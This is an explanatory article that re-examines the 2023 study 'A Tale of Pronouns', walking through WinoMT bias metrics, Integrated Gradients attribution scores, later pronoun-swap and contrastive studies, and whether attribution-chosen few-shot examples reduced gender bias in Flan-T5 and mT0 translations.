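# "A Tale of Pronouns": Using Attribution Scores to Reduce Gender Bias in Machine Translation

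## How biased were the models' translations?

Gender bias in machine translation is the tendency of a system to give people the wrong grammatical gender, most often by translating women as men. *A Tale of Pronouns* (Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, EMNLP 2023) studied it in instruction-tuned models, which are language models trained further on many tasks phrased as written instructions. These models can translate when prompted, but few researchers had checked them for bias of any kind. Attanasio and colleagues first counted the errors. They then computed attribution scores, which estimate how much each input word contributed to each output word, to see whether the models relied on the pronoun that shows a person's gender. Finally, they used those scores to choose four example translations for the prompt, hoping to make the output fairer.

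In one test sentence, a mechanic fixes a problem for an editor, "and she charged a thousand dollars". English uses "the mechanic" for either gender, but Spanish requires the masculine "el mecánico" or the feminine "la mecánica". Whoever charges for the repair did the repair, so "she" is the mechanic. The mechanic is therefore the referent of the pronoun, and the editor is the non-target profession, whose gender the English doesn't specify. People find this easy. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, reported roughly 95% human agreement on such sentences. Flan-T5, one of the two models in the 2023 study, wrote "El mecánico" and ended the sentence with "they charged him or her a thousand dollars", which omits "she".

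These errors can spread through a sentence. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, Saunders and Byrne (2020) give a German example in which their system used the masculine word for a female developer and then translated the unambiguous "she" as "er" ("he").

Attanasio and colleagues call a model biased if it relies on associations between jobs and genders instead of following the cues in the sentence. They count this as a representational harm, a harm in how a group is portrayed, because earlier studies had found that translation systems tend to link women with less prestigious work. Models can misgender men too, as when Flan-T5 translated a nurse referred to as "he" in the English as the feminine "la enfermera".

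### How WinoMT scores a translation

All the figures below are based on WinoMT, a test set that Stanovsky and colleagues assembled from two older English collections, Winogender and WinoBias. Each of its 3,888 sentences comes from a template with two occupations and a pronoun that refers to one of them. The referent is male in 1,826 sentences and female in 1,822, and the remaining 240 use "they". A sentence is stereotypical if the pronoun matches the gender that usually holds the job according to US labour statistics (a female nurse) and anti-stereotypical if it contradicts it (a male nurse). *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports 1,584 sentences of each kind and 720 that are neither.

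WinoMT needs no reference translations. A program finds the translated word for the English occupation and determines its gender from its form or article. When Stanovsky and colleagues tested this procedure, it agreed with native speakers in 87% of cases, while the speakers agreed with each other in 90%. This makes it accurate enough to detect large differences between systems, but less reliable for differences of a point or two. It also fails on some words, such as Spanish "sastre" (tailor), which has no feminine form.

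Three numbers summarise the results. One is accuracy, the share of sentences translated with the correct gender. Suppose a model translates 200 sentences, 100 about men and 100 about women. It uses the correct gender in 90 of the sentences about men and 40 of those about women, and the opposite gender in the rest. Its accuracy is 130 out of 200, or 65%.

ΔG is the gap in performance between male and female referents. The measure of performance is the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (of the masculine forms the model wrote, the share that belonged to men) and recall $R$ (of the men, the share who got a masculine form):

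$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The model wrote 150 masculine forms, 90 of them for men, which gives men a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.72. It wrote 50 feminine forms, 40 of them for women, which gives women a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.53. ΔG, the difference between the two F1 scores, is therefore about 19 points in favour of men. Zero would mean equal performance, and a negative value would mean better performance for women.

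For ΔS, sort the same sentences into a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical pile, with 50 men and 50 women in each. Say the model gets 48 men and 30 women right in the first pile, and 42 men and 10 women in the second. It is right 78% of the time when the sentence fits the stereotype and 52% when it does not, so ΔS is 26. (Stanovsky and colleagues use F1 here too; Saunders and Byrne use accuracy, which is easier to follow by hand.)

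A low ΔS can be misleading, as Saunders and Byrne point out. A model that always uses the masculine gets all the men right and none of the women, in both stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Its accuracy is 50% in each group, so its ΔS is zero, even though it never produces a feminine form. Only its ΔG, at 67 points, shows the bias. The smallest Flan-T5 comes close to this in Spanish. Its ΔS of 8.7 is the lowest that Attanasio and colleagues list for any system in that language, but its accuracy is 44.4% and its ΔG is 38.5. They warn against reading the 8.7 as fairness.

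Accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. Men are the referents in 47.0% of WinoMT, so answering "masculine" for every sentence would score 47.0%. Three of the smaller mT0 models score 46.9% or 47.0% in German, although "A Tale of Pronouns" describes their output as unstable, meaning mostly empty or not in German.

### The two models

Google tuned Flan-T5 on more than 1,800 language tasks. mT0 starts from a multilingual relative of Flan-T5's base model, and its makers tuned it on 13 kinds of task across 46 languages. Both models' tasks included translation. Each model comes in five sizes. Flan-T5 ranges from 80 million to 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and mT0 ranges from 300 million to 13 billion.

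Attanasio and colleagues kept only the largest version of each model. They had tested all ten versions on proceedings of the European Parliament, varying the prompt and the method for picking output words, and concluded that those below 11 billion parameters translated too poorly without examples in the prompt. They judged quality mainly with automatic metrics such as COMET, a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation. For mT0 in German, the score on COMET-22, the 2022 version, falls from 0.75 for the largest model to 0.60 for the next largest and 0.44 for the smallest. The cut-off is harder to defend in Spanish, where the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scores 0.78 and the 11-billion-parameter one 0.79.

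The choice of mT0 version affected the bias results. In Spanish, the 1.2-billion-parameter version beats the 13-billion one on all three WinoMT measures, with 61.5% accuracy against 51.9%, a ΔG of 5.8 against 29.7 and a ΔS of 26.7 against 33.8. It translates somewhat worse (0.75 against 0.80 on COMET-22) but is much less biased. The study's findings about mT0 are therefore specific to its largest version.

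The metrics used to judge translations may also be biased. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 metrics that score a translation without comparing it to a human reference. When the English left a person's gender open, most of them scored the masculine translation higher than an equally valid feminine one. When the English made the gender clear, ten of the 11 still made more mistakes on women than on men. In one English-to-Italian test, a typical quality threshold of 0.8 kept 75% of the masculine translations and 63% of the feminine ones.

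These metrics are related to, but not the same as, the COMET versions used in the 2023 study, and nobody has measured how a preference for masculine endings affected the choice of model. Such a preference can hardly explain a fall from 0.75 to 0.44, but it could affect the choice between two settings with nearly equal scores. When Zaranis and colleagues used metrics to pick the best of 50 candidate translations, one metric made the output slightly more masculine and another made it slightly less so.

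### Scores without examples in the prompt

The table gives the zero-shot results, where the prompt contained the instruction and the sentence but no solved examples. Marian is a conventional translation system trained on pairs of translated sentences. The authors took the figures for the three commercial services from Stanovsky and colleagues. Those figures date from 2019, so the systems may have changed in the four years before this comparison.

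| System | Spanish accuracy (%) | Spanish ΔG | Spanish ΔS | German accuracy (%) | German ΔG | German ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (11 billion) | 65.1 | 7.2 | 35.1 | 66.9 | 2.7 | -0.2 |
| mT0 (13 billion) | 52.5 | 27.8 | 42.7 | 56.3 | 26.1 | 25.6 |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 55.2 | 23.1 | 48.5 | 48.3 | 25.2 | 24.6 |
| Marian | 56.8 | 16.9 | 19.7 | 62.0 | 9.9 | 15.2 |
| Google Translate (2019) | 53.1 | 23.4 | 21.3 | 59.4 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
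| Microsoft Translator (2019) | 47.3 | 36.8 | 23.2 | 74.1 | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| Amazon Translate (2019) | 59.4 | 15.4 | 22.3 | 62.4 | 12.0 | 16.7 |

Flan-T5 has the best accuracy and the smallest ΔG in Spanish, but it depends on stereotypes far more than Marian or any of the 2019 services. mT0 ranks second to last on every Spanish measure. GPT-3.5 has the worst Spanish ΔS and the lowest German accuracy. The rest of the study excludes GPT-3.5 because attribution scores require access to a model's weights, which OpenAI does not publish.

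Small differences in this table deserve little trust, because an appendix to the same paper lists different scores for the same two models. The discrepancies are slight, such as 65.6% instead of 65.1% for Flan-T5 in Spanish, except that mT0's Spanish ΔS is 42.7 in the main results and 33.8 in the appendix. Flan-T5 therefore has the smaller gap on this measure in the main results, but mT0's is half a point smaller in the appendix, where Flan-T5 scores 34.3. On the other measures, Flan-T5 leads in both sets of scores.

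Accuracy for each group of referents is more informative than the summary scores. The groups leave out the 720 sentences without a stereotype label, which is one reason their accuracies do not average to those above.

| Accuracy (%) | Men in "male" jobs | Men in "female" jobs | Women in "female" jobs | Women in "male" jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, Spanish | 95.0 | 80.0 | 76.4 | 39.5 |
| Flan-T5, German | 80.2 | 77.1 | 64.7 | 68.1 |
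| mT0, Spanish | 94.3 | 86.0 | 36.6 | 11.5 |
| mT0, German | 91.9 | 86.2 | 38.9 | 21.7 |

Averaged over both languages, the gap in favor of men is about 21 points for Flan-T5 and 62 for mT0. Flan-T5's gap is much larger in Spanish (about 30 points) than in German (12), while mT0's is wide in both (66 in Spanish and 59 in German).

mT0's Spanish translations show both occupational stereotyping and a masculine default, a tendency to produce the masculine form whatever the sentence says. The model gets the gender right for 94.3% of men in stereotypically male jobs but only 36.6% of women in stereotypically female ones. Stereotyping alone would not produce that gap, since the occupation matches the pronoun in both cases. But the occupation does matter, because accuracy for women drops to 11.5% when the job is stereotypically male. Both biases favor the wrong form for a woman in a "male" job.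 For a man in a "female" job they conflict, and the model usually still produces the masculine form.

Flan-T5's ΔS in German is near zero because two effects cancel. The model is about three points more accurate for men in stereotypical jobs than in non-stereotypical ones, and about three points less accurate for women. This is not the problem that Saunders and Byrne describe, since the model gets the gender right for about two thirds of the women. It is still less accurate for women than for men in both kinds of job.

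The 240 sentences with "they" also test whether the models default to the masculine, because nothing in them indicates either gender. In Spanish, Flan-T5 used the masculine for the person referred to in 39% of these sentences and the feminine in 7%, compared with 50% and 5% for mT0. In most of the remaining sentences, the scoring tools could not match the occupation or determine its gender.

These results are all from 2023 and the models are now old, but newer systems still default to the masculine. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) had 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Google Translate, translate occupations from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into Spanish and French. All 15 favoured masculine forms. The Basque sentences contain no pronouns that indicate gender, so they test which gender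 a system defaults to, not whether it ignores a gender cue. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) tested both in English-to-Italian translation with two smaller models, TowerInstruct-7B and mBART. When the English didn't state a person's gender, TowerInstruct-7B used the masculine 215 times and the feminine 35 times, and mBART used them 221 and 29 times. When the English did make the gender clear, TowerInstruct-7B translated women as men 8 times and never translated men as women, while mBART translated women as men 25 times and men as women twice. No comparable test of the leading models of late 2026 appears to have been published.

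## Did the models ignore the pronoun?

Counting errors shows how often the models misgender people, but not why. A model that writes "el mecánico" for a woman may not have used "she" at all, or may have used it but still chosen the masculine because other associations outweighed it. Attanasio and colleagues concluded that the models "systematically overlook the pronoun" when they get the gender wrong. Their evidence is the pronoun attribution, which is the attribution score from the English pronoun to the translated occupation. The score's meaning depends on how they calculated it.

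### How Integrated Gradients works

The calculation starts with Integrated Gradients, a method that Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). A gradient measures how much a model's output changes when one of its inputs changes slightly. The gradient at the actual input can be zero even when that input matters. Suppose an output equals its input up to 1, then stays at 1 for any larger input. If the actual input is 2, the gradient there is zero, although the output would be 0 instead of 1 without the input.

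Integrated Gradients gets around this by taking gradients along a whole path. The path begins at a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information (for text, the 2017 paper suggests a vector of zeros), and runs in a straight line to the real input. The method averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

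Here $x_i$ is one number in the real input, $x'_i$ is the same number in the baseline, $F$ is the model's output, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example above, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is equal to the change in the output. With several inputs, the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, which is called completeness.

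A language model receives each piece of a word as an embedding, a long list of numbers, and $F$ can be the probability that it gives to one piece of the translation. Since a computer can't visit every point on the path, it samples some of them. Attanasio and colleagues used 16 steps, so in its simplest form the calculation becomes:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{16}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

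Completeness can be used to check whether 16 steps are enough, because the attributions should add up to the change in output. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), who presented the software that produced the scores in *Inseq*, chose the number of steps in their own study of gender bias so that the discrepancy stayed below 0.05. Attanasio and colleagues report no such check and don't specify their baseline. The number of steps and the baseline can both change the scores. Several mathematical results identify Integrated Gradients as the only method with certain desirable properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each of these results fixes the path in advance.

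### From many numbers to one score

The opening figure of "A Tale of Pronouns" shows the sentence "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because she won the lottery." The model's translation begins "El mecánico". The pronoun attribution measures how much "she" contributed to the word "mecánico".

Integrated Gradients gives one number for each pair of a position in the embedding of "she" and a piece of the Spanish word. The example below uses invented numbers and an embedding with only three positions (real ones have thousands). The model writes "mecánico" in two pieces, "mecán" and "ico".

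| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "she" to "mecán" | 0.02 | -0.05 | 0.01 |
| "she" to "ico" | 0.04 | 0.03 | -0.12 |
| Merged | 0.04 | -0.05 | -0.12 |

To merge the pieces, the researchers kept the number with the largest absolute value at each position, along with its sign. They then collapsed the merged row into its Euclidean norm, the length of the vector:

$$\sqrt{0.04^2 + (-0.05)^2 + (-0.12)^2} \approx 0.136$$

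The pronoun attribution is 0.136.

Squaring the numbers removes their signs, so the score measures the strength of the influence but not its direction. In the example, the three numbers for "ico" add up to -0.05, so "she" made the masculine ending less likely, as it should. If every sign were reversed, "she" would have made that ending more likely, and the score would still be 0.136. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that the size and sign of an attribution get their meaning from completeness, which the norm also loses. A high score in a wrong translation may therefore mean that the pronoun favoured the feminine but other influences outweighed it.

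The score also applies to the whole word, not just its gender. It estimates what made the model write "mecánico" rather than any other word, including words for other jobs, but the question is why the model wrote "mecánico" rather than "mecánica".

A further problem is that the 2023 study measured the pronoun's attribution only at the noun. Spanish and German usually show gender in the article, before the noun. Once the model has written "El", a masculine noun is very likely to follow, so any influence from "she" on the gender may come mainly at the article. *What Triggers my Model?* (Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems, 2025), a study of English-to-German translation, allowed for this by measuring attribution at the first point where the masculine and feminine versions differ, such as "der" against "die".

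### The averages

To compute a score, the researchers first had to find the occupation in the translation. They had GPT-3.5 translate every occupation into its masculine and feminine forms, corrected the list by hand and searched the translations for exact matches. They found a match in 64% of Flan-T5's Spanish translations and 39% of its German ones. For mT0, the figures were 70% and 49%. The rest, including more than half of the German translations, have no score. The list has only one pair of words per occupation, such as "maestro" and "maestra" for "teacher", so it misses other correct translations like "profesora". In German, the models often used synonyms, left the English word in place or mistranslated it.

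These are the average pronoun attributions where the search succeeded:

| Pronoun attribution | Men in "male" jobs | Men in "female" jobs | Women in "female" jobs | Women in "male" jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, Spanish | 0.162 | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.174 |
| Flan-T5, German | 0.149 | 0.221 | 0.266 | 0.254 |
| mT0, Spanish | 0.189 | 0.177 | 0.203 | 0.201 |
| mT0, German | 0.165 | 0.210 | 0.244 | 0.199 |

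If errors came from ignoring the pronoun, one would expect low scores where the models do badly. The averages mostly go the other way. Within the same model, language and type of job, the score is higher for women than for men in all eight comparisons, although both models translate women less accurately. (Attanasio and colleagues count six of eight, because they compare women with men within stereotypical sentences and within anti-stereotypical ones, where the two groups have different jobs.) mT0 in Spanish is the starkest case. It has a higher score for women in "male" jobs (0.201) than for men in them (0.189), yet it gets most of those women wrong and nearly all of the men right. In German, both models have their lowest score for men in "male" jobs, the group they translate best. (In Spanish that group isn't the lowest for either model.)

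This makes sense if the masculine is the default. A model can then translate "mechanic" correctly for a man without relying on "he", but for a woman it has to use "she" to override both the default and the stereotype. Attanasio and colleagues come close to this view when they write that the models produce masculine forms even after "an extra effort to consider pronouns". That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the models overlook pronouns.

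"A Tale of Pronouns" also reports that the score is higher for anti-stereotypical sentences than for stereotypical ones in three of the four combinations of model and language. Simple averages of the figures above clearly support this only for Flan-T5 in German (0.238 against 0.208). The difference is 0.0005 for Flan-T5 in Spanish and zero for mT0 in German.

The size of the scores also doesn't show that the models ignored the pronoun. As a control, the researchers computed the attribution from the first word of each sentence, "The", to the translated occupation. This attribution is higher than the pronoun's in nine of the 16 groups. Since "The" gives no information about gender, much of what the score measures probably has nothing to do with gender.

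### Right translations against wrong ones

The case that the models were "overlooking" the pronoun therefore depends on a second comparison, between the sentences they got right and those they got wrong. Attanasio and colleagues averaged the relative difference in pronoun attribution over both models and both languages.

| Group | Difference in pronoun attribution |
|---|---|
| Women in "male" jobs | -14.23% |
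| Women in "female" jobs | -13.80% |
| Men in "female" jobs | +5.03% |
| Men in "male" jobs | -2.58% |

In its text, "A Tale of Pronouns" takes the two figures for women to mean that the pronoun counts about 14% less when the models mistranslate a woman. But the table's caption defines a positive value as a higher score in *correct* translations, so -14.23% would mean that the pronoun counted less when the translation was right. That is the opposite of the paper's main finding about attribution. The preprint and the published version have the same caption.

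One of the two must be wrong, and the published averages aren't enough to tell which. Later papers have still repeated the version in the text. For instance, Hackenbuchner and colleagues summarise the study as showing that models overlooked the pronoun in mistranslations.

If the text is right and the caption has the sign backwards, pronoun attribution may follow the gender of the output more closely than it follows correctness. For women, the correct form is feminine, so a higher score in correct translations is also a higher score in feminine ones. Only the results for men, whose correct form is masculine, can separate correctness from gender. For men in "female" jobs, the score would be 5.03% higher in the wrong translations, which are mostly feminine. For men in "male" jobs, it would be 2.58% lower in the wrong translations, but that figure rests on few errors. So in three of the four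 groups, the score would be higher when the model writes the feminine, whether or not the feminine is correct. This is an inference from the published tables, and "A Tale of Pronouns" does not test it.

The 240 sentences with "they" fit this reading. Nothing in them calls for a feminine form, so a high score can't mean that the model followed a feminine cue. Yet the median pronoun attribution is higher for feminine than for masculine outputs for both models in both languages. For Flan-T5 it is 0.16 against 0.09 in Spanish and 0.18 against 0.14 in German. For mT0 it is 0.36 against 0.20 in Spanish and 0.30 against 0.20 in German. Attanasio and colleagues see these figures as further evidence that the models overlook the pronoun when they default to the masculine. The figures for feminine outputs come from only about 10 to 26 sentences each. They may also reflect particular jobs, since Flan-T5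 always made some occupations, such as nurse and receptionist, feminine in Spanish.

The way the researchers merged word pieces could also contribute to the pattern, though nobody appears to have checked this. They kept the largest score among a word's pieces, which tends to raise the scores of words split into many pieces. Feminine job titles may be split into more pieces because they are rarer in text and, in German, usually longer ("Mechaniker", "Mechanikerin").

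The paper's code repository, MilaNLProc's *interpretability-mt-gender-bias*, lists the attribution scores for both models and both languages as a released dataset, so it should be possible to find out. Anyone with the scores could recompute the disputed differences and check whether they are positive or negative. They could also compare masculine and feminine translations of the same occupation with the same pronoun, which would show whether the score depends on the translation being correct or on the gendered form the model wrote.

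### Swapping the pronoun

Changing the pronoun is a more direct way to learn whether a model uses it. Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, took pairs of WinoMT sentences that differ only in "he" or "she" and translated them into Italian. They counted a pair as correct only if the model used the right gender both times, so a model that always uses the masculine gets no pairs right.

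In one pair, an analyst consults a librarian who "knows a lot about books". All three models in the study correctly wrote "la bibliotecaria" for "she" and "il bibliotecario" for "he". None produced "la meccanica" when the English referred to a mechanic as "she". *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to three models with 7 billion parameters each. TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on text in several languages, including translations. TowerInstruct is TowerBase instruction-tuned on translation tasks.

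| Model | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Pairs correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 42.6 | 6.1 |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0 | 30.2 |
| mBART | 60.9 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2 | 48.9 | 13.1 |
| TowerBase | 47.4 | 12.3 |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6 | 36.7 |

All six models do much worse on pairs, so many of their correct translations would have been the same with the other pronoun. This is better evidence that models ignore the pronoun than anything in the attribution scores, though it comes from different models and a different language. But the pair results can overstate how often this happens. "She" might raise the probability of the feminine from 5% to 40% without changing the word the model writes, and the pair would count as a failure. The scoring software also detected no gender in 9% to 13% of the translations by the three newer models, and those count as errors too.

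Instruction tuning seems to have helped. TowerInstruct got almost three times as many pairs right as TowerBase. Accuracy rose from 22.6% to 52.0% for women and fell from 78.4% to 72.9% for men. When the researchers replaced the gendered pronouns with "they", 75.2% of TowerInstruct's gendered translations were masculine, compared with 85.6% of TowerBase's.

Manna and colleagues also examined the models' attention weights, which govern how much a model draws on each earlier word as it writes the next one. They included the article as well as the noun because Italian articles carry gender. Feminine pronouns generally received more attention than masculine ones, as they had in the 2025 study. The researchers suggest that a model needs evidence only to depart from its masculine default. This would also explain pronoun attributions that rise with feminine output, although attention and Integrated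 Gradients measure different things.

Manna and colleagues' results also show that high attention to the pronoun doesn't guarantee a correct translation. In one of the parts of the network that responded most to feminine pronouns, average attention to the pronoun was 0.11 in Llama 2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Most of the increase came with the training that turned Llama 2 into TowerBase, but the share of correct pairs improved only with instruction tuning, when attention barely changed. The researchers call their attention evidence correlational and recommend experiments that intervene inside the model.

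### Why one form and not the other?

An ordinary attribution explains the whole word. Contrastive explanations address this problem by identifying which parts of the input made the model choose one output over a named alternative, such as "mecánico" over "mecánica". The software that Attanasio and colleagues used already offered this option. When Sarti and colleagues tried it on translations of 49 Turkish job titles, the difference in probability between "he" and "she" correlated with the share of women in each job. Ordinary Integrated Gradients scores showed no significant correlation.

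In *The Unheard Alternative*, a study of speech translation, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) found that the details of the comparison matter. When someone says "I am curious" in English, an Italian translation has to use "curioso" or "curiosa". The researchers masked parts of the recording and measured how the probabilities of the two forms changed. They replaced the usual contrastive score, which subtracts one change from the other, with a score based on the share $p(t)/(p(t)+p(f))$, where $t$ is the word the model wrote and $f$ is the alternative.

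Say the model gives "curiosa" a probability of 0.60 and "curioso" 0.01. Masking one part of the recording halves both, to 0.30 and 0.005. Masking another changes them to 0.55 and 0.06. The usual score is 0.295 for the first part and 0.10 for the second, so the first ranks higher even though masking it didn't change the balance between the genders. The new score uses the share of "curiosa", which doesn't change in the first case and falls by about 0.08 in the second, so it correctly ranks the second part higher. In the researchers' English-to-French data, the usual score had a correlation of 0.93 with a non-contrastive explanation, compared with 0.33 for the new score.

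They then tested whether the highlighted parts determined the gender. Masking the top 5% switched more than 70% of feminine words to the masculine, counting only cases where the model still produced one of the two forms. Masculine words switched to the feminine at most about 30% of the time, possibly because the masculine is a default that doesn't depend on any particular part of the input. In a follow-up, *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied only the examples in which masking had changed the gender, 37% to 47% of the total. In those examples, the model with the best gender accuracy did rely on pronouns, using words such as "I" to connect the gendered term to the speaker's voice.

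## Did examples chosen by attribution make translations fairer?

Attanasio and colleagues assumed that a low pronoun attribution marks a sentence in which the model overlooks the pronoun. If so, a correct translation of that sentence might teach the model to use it. Despite the doubts about what the score measures, it could still pick useful examples, so the method should be judged by whether those examples work better than others.

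### How the method works

The method is a form of few-shot prompting, which places a few solved examples before the task and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It has five steps:

1. Rank the WinoMT sentences by pronoun attribution.
2. Keep the sentences with the lowest scores. (The paper doesn't say how many.)
3. Sample four of them: a man in a "male" job, a man in a "female" job, a woman in a "female" job and a woman in a "male" job.
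4. Have people translate the four sentences. The researchers did this themselves, since their team included a native speaker of each language.
5. Put the four sentences and their translations before every new sentence.

The prompt reuses a template from FLAN, the collection of tasks Google used to tune Flan-T5. Each example begins with the label "Q:" and the question "Translate [English sentence] to Spanish?", followed by the label "A:" and the human translation.

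The paper doesn't print the four examples. In a copy of the code repository from January 2025, Attanasio and colleagues still list them as "WIP", or work in progress. A sentence from WinoMT can show what one would look like: "The carpenter made a desk for the clerk because she needed a desk." The clerk is "she", so the translation needs "la empleada". But the English doesn't give the carpenter's gender, and Spanish forces the translator to pick one. The researchers tried three ways of inflecting this non-target profession:

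| Inflection | Translation in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Feminine | La carpintera hizo un escritorio para la empleada porque necesitaba un escritorio. |
| Masculine | El carpintero hizo un escritorio para la empleada porque necesitaba un escritorio. |
| Random | One of the two, at random |

For comparison, they also built prompts from four random WinoMT sentences, with the same balance of gender and stereotype.

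### The headline results

These are the main results for Flan-T5. ΔG is the gap between male and female referents, and ΔS is the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

| Examples in the prompt | Spanish accuracy (%) | Spanish ΔG | Spanish ΔS | German accuracy (%) | German ΔG | German ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 7.2 | 35.1 | 67.5 | 2.3 | -1.2 |
| Random | 68.9 | 4.1 | 22.2 | 67.4 | 5.5 | 24.4 |
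| Low attribution | 72.2 | 2.1 | 19.6 | 69.8 | 2.3 | -10.4 |

In Spanish, the low-attribution examples improved all three measures and beat the random examples on each. In German, they raised accuracy by 2.3 points and left ΔG unchanged, but ΔS moved away from zero to -10.4, which means the model does better on sentences that contradict the stereotype than on those that fit it. Attanasio and colleagues acknowledge that this is worse, but suggest that the gap without examples may have been small only because accuracy was lower. The 2.3-point difference in accuracy seems too small to explain the change in ΔS.

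The size of these gains is slightly uncertain because the main results and the appendix give different baselines. The Spanish baseline here comes from the main results and the German one from the appendix. With the other baseline for each language, accuracy rises by 6.6 points instead of 7.1 in Spanish and by 2.9 instead of 2.3 in German.

mT0 improved more in Spanish. Its accuracy rose from 51.9% to 60.8%, ΔG fell from 29.7 to 9.9 and ΔS fell from 33.8 to 21.1. In German it couldn't handle the prompts at all. Almost everything it wrote was empty or in the wrong language, with random examples as well as low-attribution ones, so the paper gives no scores.

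### Comparing like with like

The headline comparison favours the low-attribution examples for a reason unrelated to attribution. Attanasio and colleagues tried them with all three inflections of the non-target profession and reported the best one in each language, which was the feminine in Spanish and the masculine in German. For the random examples, they reported only random inflection. The full results in the appendix allow a fairer comparison:

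| Accuracy (%) | Inflection | Flan-T5, Spanish | Flan-T5, German | mT0, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | | 65.6 | 67.5 | 51.9 |
| Random examples | Random | 68.9 | 67.4 | 46.6 |
| Low-attribution examples | Random | 68.7 | 64.5 | 60.6 |
| Low-attribution examples | Feminine | 72.2 | 65.1 | 60.8 |
| Low-attribution examples | Masculine | 70.3 | 69.8 | 58.2 |

When both sets of examples use random inflection, the low-attribution examples lose their advantage for Flan-T5. They score 0.2 points below randomly chosen examples in Spanish and 2.9 points below them in German. For mT0 in Spanish, they still score 14 points higher. The paper doesn't make this comparison, which is based on its appendix table.

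Results on the other two measures are more mixed. For Flan-T5 in Spanish, ΔG is 4.4 with low-attribution examples and 4.1 with random ones, while the stereotype gap, ΔS, is 19.9 with low-attribution examples and 22.2 with random ones. In German, ΔS is much smaller with low-attribution examples (-7.4, compared with 24.4), while ΔG is about the same size but in favour of women (-6.8, compared with 5.5). The German ΔS is some evidence for the method, but the model had almost no stereotype gap without examples, so the random examples created one.

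The inflection of the non-target profession changes Flan-T5's accuracy by up to 3.5 points in Spanish and 5.3 in German, which is more than the main advantages over random examples (3.3 and 2.4 points). Random inflection scored lowest of the three inflections for Flan-T5 in both languages, so the random examples might also have scored higher with another inflection. A footnote mentions feminine and masculine versions of the random prompt but gives no scores for them.

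One possible explanation is the number of feminine forms in the prompt. Four examples contain eight occupations. Two of the four referents are women, so feminine inflection makes six of the eight occupations feminine, and masculine inflection makes only two of them feminine. More feminine forms might offset a masculine default in Spanish and overshoot in German, where Flan-T5 had little gap to begin with. If that were the whole story, though, random inflection should usually land between the other two. For Flan-T5, it has the lowest accuracy in both languages, and its ΔG lies outside the range of the other two as well. (Random choices for four words can come out lopsided, so this doesn't rule the explanation out.)

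Nobody could have known beforehand that the feminine would work best in Spanish and the masculine in German. The researchers learned this from the WinoMT scores, which are also the scores they report. Picking the best of three options on the test set tends to make a method look better than it is. Anyone using this method in another language would also need test data to make the same choice.

### One draw of four examples

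Attanasio and colleagues report that their examples beat random ones by a statistically significant margin. They used a bootstrap test, which repeatedly draws samples from the test sentences and checks how often one system beats the other. They drew 1,000 samples, each with 30% of the sentences. The difference in accuracy was significant at the 1% level in Spanish and the 5% level in German. (The appendix describes the examples as chosen by the attribution from the English occupation, not the pronoun. This is apparently a slip, since the rest of the paper describes the pronoun's score.)

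This test accounts for chance in the choice of test sentences, so it shows that one particular prompt probably beats another on sentences like those in WinoMT. It can't show that low-attribution examples generally beat random ones, because the result may also depend on which examples happened to be chosen, and the paper gives only one result for each kind of prompt. Testing the method would require drawing several sets of four low-attribution examples and several sets of four random ones, then comparing the average results.

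Other studies suggest that the random choice of examples can affect results considerably. *TraceLLM* (2026), which used language models to trace links between software requirements, tried five random draws of examples and ran each five times. Performance varied by 0.03 to 0.08 between draws, or 3 to 8 points on a percentage scale. Some draws were much better than no examples, and others were worse. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (2025) found that results with a single example depended heavily on the example chosen. It describes reporting averages and standard deviations over several trials as common practice.

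Gender choices can shift just as easily. *No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) put ordinary examples before sentences from WinoBias, one of the two collections behind WinoMT. On one of WinoBias's two sentence types, a model with 7 billion parameters chose women in 35% of cases with two examples and 64% with four. Another model changed little. These tasks aren't translation, so the figures don't carry over directly, but they make a difference of two or three points between two prompts hard to interpret.

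mT0's 14-point advantage is too large to dismiss this way, but it may owe something to a bad random draw. The random examples lowered mT0's accuracy from 51.9% to 46.6%, slightly less than a system would get by answering "masculine" every time. They may have disrupted the translations in general, as few-shot prompts did in German. Garbled output lowers accuracy even if the model has become no more biased, since translations with no detectable gender count as errors.

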